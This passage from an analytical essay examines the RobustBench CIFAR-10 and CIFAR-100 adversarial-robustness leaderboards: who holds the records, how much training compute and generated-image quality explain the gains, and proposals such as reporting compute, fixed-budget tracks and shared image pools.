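The Jinan networks have the highest accuracies in the table, but RobustBench did not list them in April 2026. The next table shows the leading entries it does list. The CIFAR-100 ranking dates from April 2026. The latest CIFAR-10 count, which Bunzel published in July 2026, has no entry newer than 2024.

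| Leaderboard | Entry | Robust accuracy | Where the weights came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Livermore, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | Own training |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse, WRN-94-16 | 73.10% | Livermore's network |
| CIFAR-10 | Peng, modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | Own training |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang, WRN-70-16 | 70.69% | Own training |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang, WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | Own training |
| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse, WRN-70-16 | 42.25% | Wang's network |
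| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 41.80% | Two finished networks |
| CIFAR-100 | IKL loss, WRN-28-10 | 39.18% | Own training |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang, WRN-28-10 | 38.77% | Own training |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 38.72% | Two finished networks and a small new one |

Bunzel's count still ranks MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. The table uses the score from the stronger attack, which puts MeanSparse behind the network it modifies.

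The top six CIFAR-100 entries all depend on 50 million generated images, and three of them modify or combine existing networks. Only two groups did new robust training for any of these six entries. The seventh entry is a 2020 DeepMind network that used photographs from outside the dataset.

### Do industrial laboratories hold the records?

In 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that the best-performing models were "often very large models adversarially trained by industrial labs" with large computing budgets. This was roughly right at the time, since company researchers had worked on all three available record-scale networks. But only DeepMind's was developed without a university. Four of the six researchers on the Wang network worked at Sea AI Lab, while six of the nine on the Peng network were at Georgia Tech.

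Later records have weakened the claim. A government laboratory set the 2024 record, and an all-university team then beat it.

The part about large budgets is better supported, though the budget need not be a company's. Google lent Jinan the biggest machine known to have trained any of these networks, which had 128 TPU chips, compared with 16 in DeepMind's. DeepMind trained its ImageNet networks on four times as many cores as it used for CIFAR-10, so it had the hardware to spend more on CIFAR-10 in 2021 but chose not to.

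### What the extra computing bought

The two most robust networks, Livermore's and Jinan's, came from the two largest training runs.

For the 2024 record, the Livermore scaling law makes it possible to separate the effect of scale from that of better images. The following figures are estimates from its published constants:

- Larger network and more images, at the 2023 image quality: the predicted loss falls from 0.737 to 0.699, worth about 2.8 points.
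- Better images, with the average FID down from 1.82 to about 1.74: the loss falls by another 0.002, worth about 0.15 points.

Nearly all of the three-point gain therefore came from scale. A group without the budget for a run of that size could not have achieved that gain with the same recipe.

In a second case, the modified WRN-70-16 from Peng and colleagues reached 66.33% in their paper. The leaderboard version, trained with 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs, reached 71.07%. The modified design added 1.31 points in the paper and 0.38 at full scale, so most of the final score came from the training recipe and the length of training.

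Cost cannot explain the earlier jump from 66.11% to 70.69%. Setting the 2021 and 2023 records took the same amount of training, and the 2023 record probably took less sampling. Wang and colleagues write that they replaced DDPM's images with EDM's and kept almost the same training pipeline.

Both groups also trained the same network for only 400 epochs with one million images, which shows how the generator and the budget work together:

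| Generator | 400 epochs, 1 million images | 2,000 epochs, full pool | Gain from the longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 63.58% | 66.11% | 2.5 points |
| EDM | 65.54% | 70.69% | 5.2 points |

The comparison is imperfect because the two groups used different batch sizes for the short run and different pool sizes for the long one. Even so, five times as much training added about twice as many points with the better generator as with the worse one. Zimmerli and colleagues also conclude from the Livermore results that poor synthetic data limits what scaling can achieve. A group that had doubled DeepMind's budget in 2021 would probably have gained little from the increase.

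### Was it access to better generators?

DeepMind and Wang's team both used CIFAR-10 generators that anybody could download, so neither had private early access. In 2023, Wang's team was the first to think of trying EDM.

The paper's smaller network, a WRN-28-10 trained on 20 million EDM images for 2,400 epochs, reached 67.31%. This beat both the 2021 record and the best network that used outside photographs, which stood at 66.58%. The whole run took an estimated 727 A100-hours, or about eight days on four A100s. For some months after Nvidia released EDM in 2022, that much compute was enough to take first place on CIFAR-10.

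The newer generator, EDM, also let the small network nearly match DeepMind's network of the same size with a fifth of the training epochs. The small network scored 63.35% after 400 epochs with one million EDM images, while DeepMind's scored 63.38% after 2,000 epochs with 100 million DDPM images.

Wu and colleagues say they could not train on the Livermore team's 300 million images because the team had not released them when Wu and colleagues submitted their paper. They expected their transformer to do even better with those images. Cost does matter here, because a new pool of that size is expensive to make.

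### Was it shared code?

Starting from working code seems nearly essential to setting a record. The 2023 and 2024 programs were both developed from public code, and the Jinan team copied most of the 2023 settings when it trained with JAX.

Debenedetti's team, which wrote its own program, never came close to the records, and limited compute was only part of the reason. The team used more than ten thousand GPU-hours, enough for one full 2,000-epoch run of WRN-70-16, which would have taken about 7,700 GPU-hours at the speed the team reported on V100s. But it was studying how robustness grows with compute, so it needed to train hundreds of smaller networks. Its older DDPM images also limited its results.

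Code can't explain the order at the top, however, since everybody there had a working version. It explains who got into the race.

### Has interest in CIFAR-10 faded?

No new entries have appeared since 2024, which could mean that the next record has become too expensive to set or that people have stopped caring about it.

None of the leading results since 2021 comes from a company alone. Cost doesn't explain this well for large companies, which probably have other priorities. A company that trains large language models could easily afford the estimated $41,000 for the 2024 record.

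The results themselves may have discouraged people. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that a large further gain from scaling was impractical, and that some of the attacked test images no longer match their labels. There is little appeal in paying ten times as much for a three-point gain on a test that includes such images.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) calls RobustBench the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tests robustness tools on ten networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, uses Wang's network as its example of the state of the art, although Livermore's had been three points ahead for about two years. Researchers seem to want a reliable list of robust networks more than the newest record.

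Old records also look more durable on the leaderboard than they are. Wang's CIFAR-100 network still ranked first in April 2026, about three years after publication, although Jinan's smaller transformer had already matched it and the larger one had beaten it. It is unclear whether the Jinan team never submitted its networks or the maintainers never added them. Either way, Wang's first place is not evidence that nobody could afford to beat the record.

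Cost explains most of the 2024 gain and keeps many university groups from trying for records, but it does not explain the larger gain in 2023 or the companies' absence. The Jinan team, which had the most hardware, writes that its experiments may require too much computing for researchers with fewer resources to run. The team tested the mixing ratio on its small transformer because using the large one would have required too much computing.

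### What the ranking encourages

Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that none of the popular robustness benchmarks accounted for training cost. Three of these researchers (Debenedetti, Andriushchenko and Sehwag) had helped create RobustBench, so they were partly criticizing their own work.

The leaderboard still did not report training compute in 2026. According to Bunzel, it lists each network's clean and robust accuracy, design, publication venue and year, and whether it used extra data. The CIFAR-100 page has no column for training compute either. The closest information is a remark under some entries, such as "It uses additional 50M synthetic images in training."

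Under these rules, a gain of a tenth of a point counts the same whether it came from a better idea or another thousand processor-hours. Livermore's WRN-82-8 beat the 2023 record with less than a third of the weights, so it takes much less compute to run, but models are ranked only by accuracy. A team that wants first place should therefore put its whole budget into one large network, even though training several smaller ones would be a better way to find out whether its method works.

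The column for extra data also favors groups with more compute. It flags the use of outside photographs, but a network trained with 50 million generated images counts as having used no extra data. The distinction is reasonable because the generator learned only from the original training set. However, it lets a group move up the no-extra-data category by using more compute, though not by adding outside photographs.

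The focus on a single setting makes this worse. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as the benchmark's most commonly reported task. The Livermore team tested only on CIFAR-10, and the Jinan team gave that as one reason for leaving the Livermore result out of the main comparison.

The incentives are sound in one respect. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-100 models by the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has produced. MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack score there but ranks second. A method that merely confuses the standard attack can lose its place when somebody finds a better attack.

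### Reporting the compute

The easiest change would be to publish the number of training operations next to each accuracy. For wide residual networks trained with the record recipe, anyone can calculate this number from the number of weights and the number of images shown during training, using the Livermore team's formula. Debenedetti and colleagues cite earlier calls to treat efficiency as a measure of success alongside accuracy. If operations were listed, a network that matched the 2023 record with 20% fewer of them would count as progress.

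Researchers count operations differently. Wu and colleagues give 38.8 billion for one forward pass of WRN-70-16, and Debenedetti and colleagues give 77.6 billion. The second figure is twice the first almost certainly because one count treats a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single operation.

The second discrepancy is in how the papers count backward passes. Debenedetti's profiler could not measure them, so the team counted each as two forward passes, even during the attack. This gives 37 passes per image for the standard recipe, compared with Livermore's 27. Together, the two discrepancies could make the same run appear to use 2.7 times as much compute in one paper as in another.

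An operation count is also a poor guide to how long a run takes, and both teams left out the computation used to sample the images. It would be better to ask for the network, the number of images shown, the number of attack steps, the size of the pool, and the processor-hours for sampling, training and the search. Groups already have most of this information. The hours spent on failed experiments would be the hardest to check, and they are often the largest item.

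### A track with a fixed budget

A leaderboard could also rank networks trained within the same compute limit. A natural choice would be 400 epochs of WRN-28-10 with ten attack steps, or about $5.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which takes a day on four A100s. Wang's existing results at that limit could be the first entries. They range from 63.35% with the basic settings to 65.50% with more images and a larger batch. Small groups would have enough compute to compete and to repeat their runs.

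But a limit on the final run would still let a rich laboratory try a thousand settings and submit the best one. The organisers would also have to decide whether to count a MeanSparse network as using almost no compute or to include the 20,500 A100-hours used to produce the weights it modifies. They would face a similar question about a method that uses a downloaded diffusion model during training.

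The winner of a small track might also be useless at record scale, because some methods that help in short runs do harm in long ones. Two or three budgets would be better than one because they would show whether a method's advantage shrinks as training gets longer.

### Sharing the images

Wang's 50 million images are the best argument for shared pools. The Jinan team and the Taiwanese group that used the diffusion model's activations both trained on them. If ten groups each generated a pool of that size, they would use about 4,370 A100-hours in total, compared with 437 for one pool that all of them could download. Using the same images also makes comparisons fairer, because differences in accuracy can't come from the images.

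A standard pool of generated images would save a modest amount for a group that wants a record, because sampling made up only 14% of the cost of the 2023 run. It could also slow progress. The gain in 2023 came from replacing the images everybody was using, which a rule fixing the pool in 2021 would have prevented. Maintainers could avoid this by adding a new pool whenever a clearly better generator appears, and by keeping a separate category for groups that generate their own images.

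Lending hardware covers most of the cost. It worked for Jinan, but it lets the company that owns the processors decide who can compete.
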